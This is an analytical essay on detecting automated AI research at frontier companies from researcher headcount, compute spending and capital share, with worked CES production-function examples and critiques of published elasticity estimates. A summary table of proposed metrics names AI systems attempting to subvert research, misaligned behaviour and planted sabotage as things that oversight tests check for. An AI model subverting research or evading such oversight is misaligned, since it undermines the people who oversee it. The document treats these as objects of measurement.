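# Detecting the automation of AI research from headcount, compute allocation and capital share

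## What counts as automated AI research, and why look for indirect signs

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do work in AI research and development that people did before, or would otherwise do. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, pursue it openly. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's stated goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Some observers see the start of a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow, while others think the same tools are about as revolutionary as the spreadsheet.

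Outsiders who want to know how far AI research has been automated depend mostly on what companies choose to publish, which is patchy. Some researchers have therefore turned to data that companies keep for ordinary business reasons: how many researchers they employ, how much those researchers' performance varies, what they use their computing power for, and how they split the research budget between computing and pay. Whether these data can reveal automation depends first on what counts as automation.

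### What AI researchers do

Economists usually track automation by splitting jobs into tasks. Their standard tool is O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer research scientists lists duties too vague to help, such as analysing problems to develop hardware and software solutions. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists more than sixty more specific tasks at frontier companies and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

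Suppose a team wants its company's next model to be better at repairing large programs, and suspects that the training data contains too many trivial examples. Someone has to decide to give this idea computer time ahead of the others in the queue. The team then designs a test, perhaps training one small model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, and agrees on what score would count as success. It writes the filter, assembles the data and debugs the code. While the models train, people or software watch for crashes and odd behaviour, and restart the run when a machine fails. Afterwards, the team works out whether any improvement in the score came from the filter or from luck. Finally, it explains the result to whoever plans the next big model, and that conversation usually leads to the next idea.

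AI's role can differ a lot from one step to the next. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person still drives and reviews everything, while at 4 the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and the person supervises. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, which it calls subjective. A single figure for how automated a company is would mislead, because an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) might rate a 4 for writing the data filter and a 1 for choosing the project.

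### Ability, use, replacement and speed

People often treat four separate claims as one: that AI can do research tasks, that researchers use it for those tasks, that it replaces human labour, and that AI progress speeds up. Each can be true even if the next is false.

Results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, suggest that AI can do more work than firms use it for. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on the benchmark, yet Epoch AI found that AI's economic impact was still muted. Muted impact doesn't necessarily mean little use, but it makes it unlikely that firms have handed over all the work that the scores suggest AI could do.

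Examples of AI being used without replacing human work are easy to find inside AI companies. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of one company said he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. He could never have made so many himself, and most would not have existed without AI, so it would be wrong to count them as a thousand pieces of work taken from people.

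AI can replace researchers without speeding up research. If agents wrote all of the data-filter team's code, the company could let two engineers go, but if its computers were already fully booked, each experiment would wait as long as before. The company would save two salaries without finishing the work any sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general case, in which AI takes over most research tasks but one that still needs people, such as setting the overall direction, becomes a bottleneck that holds up the rest. The paper adds that automating this last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measurements.

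AI progress can also speed up without automation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That buys more experiments and larger models, whether humans or AI systems write the code.

Three terms distinguish these cases. *Automation* means that AI carries out the work. *Augmentation* means that AI makes a human researcher more productive without removing the need for one, as with the thousand environments. *Acceleration* means faster AI progress, whatever the cause. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation, and they deliberately draw no clean line between helping researchers and replacing them. That is reasonable for a broad survey, since real workflows mix the two, but it rules out automation without acceleration by definition,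 and the data-filter team shows that this can happen in practice. Chan and colleagues define automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, which leaves open whether it speeds up research.

### Where the computing goes

Two of the three kinds of company data concern compute, the processing done by the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A frontier company uses compute in four main ways.

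*Experiments* test ideas, mostly at small or medium scale. A *final training run* produces a model that the company releases under a name. *Inference* is running a model after training. It is *external inference* when customers use the model and *internal inference* when the company itself uses it, mainly as a coding or research agent. Everything except external inference counts as research compute.

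Most research compute spending goes to work other than final training runs, contrary to the popular picture. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the much smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, models that were never released and other research work. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the shares of actual computation may differ from these shares of spending.

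These categories overlap. A company that uses a finished model to write synthetic training data is running inference, though the purpose is training. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, because the model produces attempts for a grader to score. An agent that tests the data filter draws on two budgets, because its own reasoning is internal inference while the training runs it launches are experiments. A company could therefore hand much of its research to agents and find that much of the extra computing is counted as "experiments".

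### Why benchmark scores leave the question open

The obvious way to find out what AI can do in research is to test it, and companies regularly publish the results of such tests. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, is repeatable and can give early warning because ability comes before adoption. But it covers only part of the first of the four claims above.

Existing tests focus heavily on software engineering. Toner and colleagues rank research abilities from engineering, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. There is some evidence of ability higher up. Chan and colleagues cite work by Wen and others (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better, in some cases beating human experts. But choosing between two ideas that are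 already written down is a small part of running a research programme.

Even the measure that forecasters rely on most has this gap. The nonprofit METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Epoch AI objects that METR's tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Chan and colleagues add that test questions can leak into training data, that results depend on the software around the model, and that most tests have the AI work alone when in practice it works with people. Tests also stop registering improvement once a model reaches their ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did so on all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations.

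A capable tool does not always save time. Toner and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and others, which found that AI could slow experienced open-source developers down. The trial used tools from early 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to productivity today, but it is still a good reason to measure AI's use and effects separately from its ability.

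### The dispute over how far automation could go

Better data would help, though perhaps less than one would hope. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed-door workshop for people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner et al., January 2026) summarises the discussions. The participants agreed that companies already used AI heavily in their research and that an "intelligence explosion", in which improvements compound until AI far outstrips people, was possible and worth preparing for. They disagreed widely on how likely it was, and often misunderstood each other because they had different pictures of how automation unfolds. The paper describes four of these pictures.

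In the *explosion* scenario, AI takes over a growing fraction of research. A productivity gain of perhaps 20% becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, because faster research soon makes it possible to automate the tasks that were still hard to automate. The *fizzle* scenario starts the same way, but each round of improvement yields too little to drive the next, and AI abilities level off early even as automation continues.

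The third picture borrows *Amdahl's law* from computer science. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the steps happen in sequence, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If 90% of the work became instantaneous, research would go only ten times faster until someone automated the remaining tenth. In the *expanding pie* picture, each time AI masters a set of tasks, further progress turns out to need new contributions that only people can make.

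The workshop found that evidence may not narrow down these views, since each camp can explain away what the other finds. For example, models in mid-2025 were clumsy with a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame only poor software around the model. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks can mean that the rest will soon follow, or that AI has done the easy ones and progress is about to stall.

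This also affects how to read company data. In an expanding pie, a company could automate a great deal and keep hiring. Someone who expects an explosion would interpret the same headcount figure quite differently.

### Fourteen metrics, and three that outsiders can reach

Chan and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published the most systematic proposal for measuring the automation of AI research in March 2026. Their 14 metrics cover the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress, and people's ability to oversee the research. The metrics are divided into four groups by data source.

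| Group | Source of the data | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Controlled tests | AI performance on research tasks, alone and compared with people and mixed teams; whether oversight catches planted sabotage; misaligned behaviour; compute needed to reach a given score |
| Survey-based | Questions to staff | Productivity gains; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | Monitoring of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
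| Organisational | Company records and policies | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of compute; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

The organisational group attracts interest mainly because three of its four metrics need hardly any new measurement. Companies already keep records of who works where and for how much, track compute closely to control costs, and total their research spending for budgets and tax. The fourth metric, permission lists, shows a company's stated policy, which it may not follow in practice.

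Outsiders can also estimate part of this without the company's help. They can track headcount and hiring through sources such as LinkedIn. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of investor documents that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024. But it had to assume that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years, and it merged "training" and "research" because it could not tell how the company distinguished them. The estimate also doesn't separate out compute for the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff were running, which is the part that bears most directly on automation.

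Indirect signs are also harder to distort, at least in principle. A company has reason to overstate its automation to impress investors, or to understate it for fear of regulation. It has less room to misstate its payroll and computing bills, because it also needs those figures to run the business.

The CSET workshop rated these data less highly. It listed research spending and employment patterns among its indicators but marked neither as especially feasible to collect or especially valuable. It preferred the size of the tasks that companies delegate to AI, measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Employment could be slow to change, since a company might sideline its researchers well before it stops hiring them.

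Each indicator should change when automation rises and stay the same when it doesn't. Headcount fails the first condition when a company hands its coding to agents and hires more people to direct them, because automation has risen but the number of researchers hasn't fallen. Compute's share of spending fails the second when a company doubles its computing budget while everyone works exactly as before. The added spending is a confounder, a cause other than automation that produces the same reading.

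## How cheaper research labour changes spending on people and compute

Automation of AI research may be detectable from payrolls and computing bills because AI lowers the cost of research labour. If an engineer with an agent finishes in one day what used to take four, the company pays a quarter as much for the same work. A company that wants the most research for its money then changes its mix of people and compute, which changes its headcount and the split of its research budget. Chan and colleagues reason that headcount could fall if a few researchers with AI can do much of the necessary work, and that compute's share of spending should rise as AI takes over work from people.

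The premise that AI makes research labour cheaper is easy to accept, though faster coding doesn't necessarily make a researcher cheaper. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) points out that the gain depends on how much code matters relative to thinking, writing, experiments and communication, and on whether more code makes those activities more or less valuable. The premise that companies then change their mix of people and compute holds only with a delay. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, needs months of planning and reserved hardware, as Chan and colleagues note, so a company can't swap chips for people from one week to the next.

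Even if both premises hold, spending could shift toward either compute or people. Suppose agents make the team that wants to filter its training data four times as productive. The team needs fewer people for the work it had planned, but each new idea now costs less to work out, so the company may want many more of them. If every idea still needs its own week on the chips, the extra ideas only lengthen the queue, and the company does better to move money from salaries to compute. If careful thought can replace some experiments, for instance by showing that a filter can't work before anyone trains a model on the filtered data, the company may do better to hire more people and rent fewer chips.

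### A case in which nothing moves

Economists analyse choices like this with a *production function*, a formula for how much a company produces from given amounts of its inputs. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function. Applied to research, it is

F = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

where F is research effort, K is compute, L is research labour and γ is a number between 0 and 1. One percent more compute raises research effort by about γ percent, and one percent more labour raises it by about 1 − γ percent.

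A company gets the most from its budget when the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research as the last dollar spent on labour. One more unit of compute adds γF/K, and one more unit of labour adds (1 − γ)F/L. If *r* is the price of a unit of compute and *p* the price of a unit of labour, the condition is γF/(rK) = (1 − γ)F/(pL), which rearranges to

rK / pL = γ / (1 − γ)

The left side of the equation is spending on compute divided by spending on labour, and the right side contains no prices. If labour becomes four times cheaper, the company buys four times as much of it and spends the same amount on it as before.

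Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, then, AI could make researchers a hundred times as productive without changing headcount or capital share, provided the AI cost almost nothing to run. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use this function as their baseline for how compute limits AI research. They guess that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of a frontier company's combined spending on compute and researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a similar figure from Cottier and others (2024), who put researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of training models. A split of 30% for labour and 70% for compute is therefore a reasonable starting point.

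Cunningham and colleagues also show that the link between spending and usefulness doesn't depend on a Cobb-Douglas production function. For any company that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort grows when that input grows by one percent. They argue that even when a company optimises badly, the shares still reflect what it believes each input is worth.

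### When the shares do move

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function, drops the assumption that spending shares never change. It adds one number, the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how readily a company replaces one input with another when their relative cost changes. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, the company raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ percent. The function is

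F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and it turns into Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. Below 1 the inputs are complements: more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Above 1 they are substitutes.

AI affects research labour through *researcher uplift*, the factor *a* by which it multiplies what a researcher gets done in a given time. With *H* hours of human work, the company has *L = aH* units of research labour. If an hour costs the wage *w*, a unit of research labour costs *w/a*.

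In the CES function, one more unit of labour adds ((1−γ)/γ) × (K/L)^(1/σ) times as much research as one more unit of compute. At the cheapest mix this number equals the ratio of the two prices, (w/a)/r. Solving for the mix gives

K/L = [(γ/(1−γ)) × (w/a)/r]^σ

Turning this upside down and multiplying by the price ratio converts quantities into spending:

spending on labour / spending on compute = ((1−γ)/γ)^σ × [(w/a)/r]^(1−σ)

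Labour's share of the budget is this ratio divided by one plus itself, or written out:

labour's share = (1−γ)^σ (w/a)^(1−σ) / [(1−γ)^σ (w/a)^(1−σ) + γ^σ r^(1−σ)]

When AI makes labour cheaper, w/a falls. Labour's share then falls if σ is below 1, because the exponent 1 − σ is positive, and rises if σ is above 1, because the exponent is negative. A change in wages or in the price of compute works through the same ratio, so it could be mistaken for automation.

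### A company with thirty researchers

A hypothetical company spends $100 million a year on research, with $30 million going to 30 researchers at $1 million each and $70 million to compute. AI then makes every hour of the researchers' work four times as productive at negligible cost. Wages, the price of compute and the budget stay the same, so only *a* changes. The ratio of labour spending to compute spending, initially 30/70, is therefore multiplied by 4^(σ−1).

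With an elasticity of 0.5, that factor is one half. The ratio drops to 15/70, labour's share falls to about 18%, and the company keeps about 18 researchers, a cut of 41%. It spends the savings on 18% more compute. With an elasticity of 1, the factor is 1, and neither staff nor compute changes. With an elasticity of 2, the factor is 4, the ratio rises to 120/70, and labour's share rises to about 63%. The company more than doubles its research staff and cuts its compute by nearly half to pay for them.

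| Elasticity of substitution | Labour's share of the budget | Researchers on $100 million | Researchers on $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, any value | 30% | 30 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 18 | 53 |
| 1 | 30% | 30 | 90 |
| 2 | 63% | 63 | 189 |

Every row below the first has the same uplift, yet headcount falls by two fifths in one row and doubles in another. Headcount falls when the elasticity is 0.5, which is also where AI achieves least. The same $100 million buys 38% more research effort in that row, compared with 52% more at an elasticity of 1 and 90% more at 2. Treating a shrinking research staff as a sign of powerful AI would therefore rank these companies in reverse order.

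The last column shows what happens when the budget triples. In the CES function a larger budget scales up both inputs equally, so labour's share doesn't change and headcount is three times what it would be on the original budget. Headcount therefore rises at every elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company grows from 30 researchers to 53, and an outsider who sees that growth can't tell that it would have employed 90 without AI. At that elasticity, budget growth of 70% is enough to cancel the fall in headcount. Real budgets have grown much faster. At the rates Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI after November 2022, compute spending multiplies by about 3.7 each year and staff by 2.3.

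### Who pays for the agents

The analysis so far has assumed that AI costs nothing to run, which simplifies the algebra but is increasingly untrue. Agents run on chips, so internal inference is a third input alongside people and experiment compute. Suppose that for every dollar of researchers' pay, a lab now also spends a dollar on inference for their agents. A unit of research labour then costs half as much as before AI, instead of a quarter, and half of that cost goes to chips.

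| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers on $100 million | Labour's share, with agents counted as labour | Compute's share, with agents counted as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, any value | 30 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 23% | 88% |
| 1 | 15 | 30% | 85% |
| 2 | 23 | 46% | 77% |

Headcount now falls and compute's share rises at every elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, what an outsider would conclude depends entirely on how accountants classify agents. Labour's share rises from 30% to 46% if they count agents as labour, while compute's share rises from 70% to 77% if they count agents as compute. The formula that Chan and colleagues propose for the capital share includes all research compute in the numerator, including agents. This helps the indicator, because spending on agents raises it even where cheaper labour would lower it. With strong substitutes, the two effects cancel out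 when inference costs about 68 cents per dollar of pay.

The elasticity σ describes substitution between research labour, whether human or AI, and compute for experiments. Replacing a person with an agent is instead a substitution within research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only this second kind and deliberately leaves out experiment compute. In its model, a developer divides people and AI compute among research tasks to maximise output. Better technology gives more AI research per unit of compute and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share reached zero and agents were cheaper than people, the developer would hire nobody and spend its whole budget on compute, whatever the value of σ.

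Almost nothing is known about how much agents cost in practice. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what AI companies spend on inference for their own research. They do quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, in which the company reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. They nevertheless assume that this spending is small compared with pay and experiments, which could be true if it started from a tiny base. But even another tenfold rise would make it hard to keep calling the cost negligible.

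Individual tasks give a rough idea of what research labour costs. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR compared the costs of human and AI work on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or some $2,500, to make training one percent faster, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on the same task, enough to pay people for about four such improvements. The models started from a highly optimised version, and their contributions were small. At those prices, the company would still have to wait for cheap research labour.

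### Estimating the elasticity from companies' choices

The outcome depends on σ, which has been estimated for other industries. Oberfield and Raval (2021), for example, found a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for US manufacturing. At 0.7, the thirty-researcher company would shrink to 22 researchers. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing countries that cites this range, warns that it describes traditional capital. For AI, the study tries values from 0.8 to 1.6, which fall on both sides of the threshold of 1.

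Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the most direct attempt to estimate this elasticity for AI research, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether a shortage of compute would hold back such an explosion. If labour and compute are complements, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would soon run short of compute for experiments. In the thirty-researcher company, with an elasticity of 0.5 and compute held fixed, infinite labour would raise research effort by only 43%. This limit rises quickly as σ approaches 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, at an elasticity equivalent to about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress around thirtyfold.

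Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from what AI companies chose to buy. The condition for the cheapest mix, with logarithms taken on both sides, becomes a straight line:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

The slope of the line is the elasticity σ. It is large if companies bought a lot more compute per employee whenever people became more expensive relative to chips, and small if they hardly reacted. The uplift *a* is missing because Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research work before 2025. They thought this assumption was very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

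They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcount came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Research compute was the hardest to find, so they estimated it by dividing Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three. They chose that ratio because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

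The baseline regression gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. As chips became far cheaper relative to people, companies bought so much more compute per employee that wages fell as a share of spending.

The other version assumes that experiments must scale up with the models they are meant to improve. A test that was informative for GPT-2 may be of little use for a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. This adds training compute as a control in the regression. The estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically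 indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements. Measured this way, the price of experiments had risen faster than researchers' wages, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. The same decline in the wage share now meant that companies had kept buying experiments even as they became more expensive relative to researchers.

After a fourfold uplift, the thirty-researcher company would employ about 79 researchers if the elasticity is 2.58 and about 10 if it is zero.

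### Objections to both estimates

The gap between the two estimates comes from the choice of model, not from random error. In simulations that allow for mistakes in the data, the standard errors rise to about 0.66 for the baseline and 0.42 for the version with frontier experiments, but one estimate is still more than two standard errors above 1 and the other more than two below.

Whitfill and Wu themselves give a reason to distrust the baseline. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute as a control should not change the slope, but the slope collapsed. An obvious explanation is that companies bought more compute per person because larger models worked better, and would have done so even if chips had not become cheaper. The regression would then wrongly attribute an effect of the race to build larger models to falling prices. The baseline is also weaker in recent data. From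 2020 onwards the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with people and compute being complements.

Better algorithms let a company run the same experiment on fewer chips, so the rental price of a chip understates how fast experiments became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute for this, their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar to the others, which is hard to accept because an elasticity below 1 means that labour and compute are complements. Still, the standard error of 0.10 leaves the estimate close to Cobb-Douglas. With an elasticity of 0.89, the thirty-researcher company would end up with 27 people, a change that ordinary staff turnover could hide.

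The version with frontier experiments has a deeper flaw in its data. Research compute is by assumption always one third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments is the same in every company and every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The outcome variable is compute per employee and the regression holds training compute fixed, so only headcount can vary. The regression therefore measures whether a company employed fewer people when people were relatively expensive, given the size of its models. Finding no such pattern among four fast-growing companies is weak evidence about how they trade off people against experiments.

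Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute outside the final training runs is a third of training compute, which is also doubtful. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 would make it more than nine times as large as the final training runs. The constant in the regression would absorb an error of the same factor in every observation, but a ratio that changed as companies grew would bias both estimates.

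Whitfill and Wu also tried to account for reverse causation. If some other advance made researchers more productive with compute, it could raise both their wages and the compute they used, which would look like substitution in the regression. They therefore used only the part of the wage-to-compute price ratio that tracks local pay for skilled workers, which a single AI company can hardly influence. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 for the baseline and 0.13 for frontier experiments. However, local pay predicts the price ratio only weakly in the frontier case, where the usual test statistic is 9.9, just under the conventional minimum of 10.

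Both versions share some weaknesses. PitchBook's headcounts include sales and operations staff, so they are informative only if researchers made up a constant fraction of employees. Rental prices stand in for the cost of chips, although companies own many of the chips they use. The model treats all researchers as interchangeable, although the industry pays a few of them far more than the rest. The data also end just before agents began to do much research, so even a perfect estimate would describe how companies used people and compute before the change that the indicators are supposed to detect.

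### Looking for better evidence

No later estimate has settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. It leaves open whether the need for experiment compute grows with model size, the point on which the two versions differ. In an accompanying note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists add that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, overwhelming.

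*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research judgement, provides a small amount of newer evidence. It had the model Opus 5.0 plan and interpret experiments with different amounts of thinking, and more thinking generally made the research more compute-efficient. The set-up with the most thinking was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary maximum setting, but cost 53% more in total. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency. Labour and compute would be substitutes if better-chosen experiments saved compute in this way.

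Experiments inside companies would be more convincing. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose also varying the amount of labour, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. They also describe the much cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

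To be useful, the survey would need to ask about a tenfold increase in researchers instead of a doubling. For a company that starts with 30% of its spending on labour, doubling the researchers alone would raise research effort by 18% if the elasticity is 0.5, by 23% if it is 1 and by 26% if it is 2. Managers can't guess precisely enough to tell these gains apart. With ten times as many researchers, the gains would be 37%, 100% and 172%.

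## Researcher headcount

Chan and colleagues define this indicator as the number and seniority of AI researchers at frontier companies, split by team, so that a company would report its pre-training researchers separately from its trust and safety staff. They exclude people who build products or features on top of existing models, and business, operations, marketing and legal staff. In principle, a company needs only its own personnel files to produce the count.

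### Who counts as a researcher

This sorting is hard because job titles are a poor guide to who does research. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a tracker of job advertisements, listed a "Software Engineer, Collective Communication" and a "Research Engineer, Retrieval & Search, Applied Engineering" among OpenAI's openings. Collective communication is the exchange of data between chips during training, so the software engineer probably helps to develop models and belongs in the count. The research engineer would join applied engineering, which suggests work on products, and so probably doesn't belong. A search for the word "research" would misclassify both. A "Software Engineer, Data Acquisition" is harder to place, because models need data to learn but few people would call the person who collects it a researcher.

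Anthropic's job titles can be even less informative. The theoretical computer scientist Jelani Nelson joined the company in July 2026, and TrueUp, a site that compiles data on technology companies, lists him as a "Member of Technical Staff". An outsider can't tell from that title whether someone trains models or builds products, or how senior they are.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its staff use coding agents, compares "researchers" with "other OpenAI teams", so "researchers" seems to mean everyone in the research organisation, whatever their title. That grouping is sensible for reporting who uses a tool, but a headcount based on it could include a project manager who never runs an experiment and omit an engineer in another department who keeps the training clusters running.

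Another approach is to count people who publish. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that had 25,677 authors in 2025. This works well for comparing countries over time, but it misses company researchers who keep their results secret. Google ranked first among institutions in 2022, and Peking University ranked first in 2025. Chinese research may have grown, or Google may have published less, but neither would mean that Google employs fewer researchers.

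Keeping the same definition of "researcher" matters more for spotting a trend than which definition a company picks. Automation makes consistency difficult because it changes the jobs. If agents write most of the code, a company might merge its research engineers and researchers into one role, and its count of "researchers" would jump even if it hired no one.

### Why headcount might fall, and why it might not

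If research output kept growing while the research staff shrank, automation would be one of the likelier explanations. Chan and colleagues point out that a smaller staff would also mean fewer people to check the AI's work, and that decisions about dangerous systems could end up with a handful of people.

Whether headcount falls depends on how much more research the company wants. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an economics newsletter post by aleximas, illustrates this with a factory where ten workers each make one calculator a day. Suppose each worker learns to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, the factory fires nine people. If they buy far more once the price drops, it may hire instead. An AI company is mostly its own customer for research, and it can usually think of more experiments than it has run.

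A deeper objection is that people can become more valuable as AI takes over more of their work, until it takes over all of it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which every task has to go right. The title refers to a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on the general principle that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

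In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a job's output is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and the quality of each task depends on how long the worker spends on it. Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, and each task's quality equals the hours spent on it. If the worker spends an hour on each, output is 1. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 1, the worker can spend 10/9 of an hour on each of the other nine, and output rises to (10/9)^9, or about 2.6. Even if the machine's quality were only 0.39, output would still be about 1, because the worker's extra time on the other tasks would make up for it.

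More generally, if machines do *k* of *n* tasks at quality *θ* and the worker has *h* hours, output is

θ^k × (h/(n−k))^(n−k)

With nine of the ten tasks automated at a quality of 1, the worker spends all ten hours on the last task and output is 10.

The exact numbers assume that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, which is generous, since a two-day check of an experiment is seldom twice as good as a one-day check. But the main point holds even if quality rises more slowly with time, because the time that automation frees still goes to the tasks that limit the result. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation. They also find that common indices, which add up how much of each job AI could do, will overstate how many people lose their jobs.

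AI research plausibly fits this description. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. A poor choice of direction can waste all the agents' later work, so good judgement becomes more valuable as the agents do more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their metric, because headcount could stay high or even rise for as long as such activities delay full automation.

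### Ten people and ten tasks

Suppose a research project consists of ten equal tasks, each of which takes one person a week, so ten people finish one project a week. AI then takes over nine of the tasks at negligible cost, and a project needs only one person for a week. If the company has enough compute for ten projects a week, its ten people can each finish one, and headcount doesn't change. If it has compute for only one project a week, it needs only one person and can let the other nine go.

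| Tasks automated | Human work per project | Projects a week by ten people with plentiful compute | People needed with compute for one project a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 person-weeks | 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 person-weeks | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 person-weeks | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 person-week | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | none | as many as compute allows | 0 |

When compute is scarce, headcount tracks automation perfectly. But the company still finishes only one project a week, so automation saves money without speeding up research. When compute is plentiful, research goes ten times faster and headcount doesn't change. A fall in headcount is therefore a better sign of savings than of faster research, and most people who worry about automated AI research want to know whether research is speeding up.

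Once the tenth and last task is automated, the company no longer needs any of its remaining researchers, however many there are. With plentiful compute, the same ten researchers are most productive just before that happens.

Companies also have an unusually strong reason to automate the last task. In a hypothetical example from a post by aleximas, automating any one task costs $10 million. A company that automates a task while 19 others still need a person has to keep that person, whereas automating the last task saves the whole salary. One reader of the post inferred that such jobs could disappear almost overnight, after years of becoming more valuable.

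*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) expresses the same idea as a probability. If AI can do a fraction *β* of all tasks, and tasks fall into jobs at random, then the probability that AI can do all *τ* core tasks of a job is *β^τ*. For jobs with ten core tasks, automating half of all tasks would fully automate about one job in a thousand. The share of jobs fully automated would rise to 11% when AI can do 80% of tasks, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Headcount would therefore barely change for most of the process and then drop steeply.

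Jobs tend to combine related tasks rather than a random mix. A model that writes good code is usually good at debugging it too, so jobs made up of similar tasks would be fully automated earlier than the formula predicts. Different jobs would also be fully automated at different times, so a large company with many kinds of researcher would see several smaller drops in headcount instead of one collapse, probably starting with the jobs that are mostly coding.

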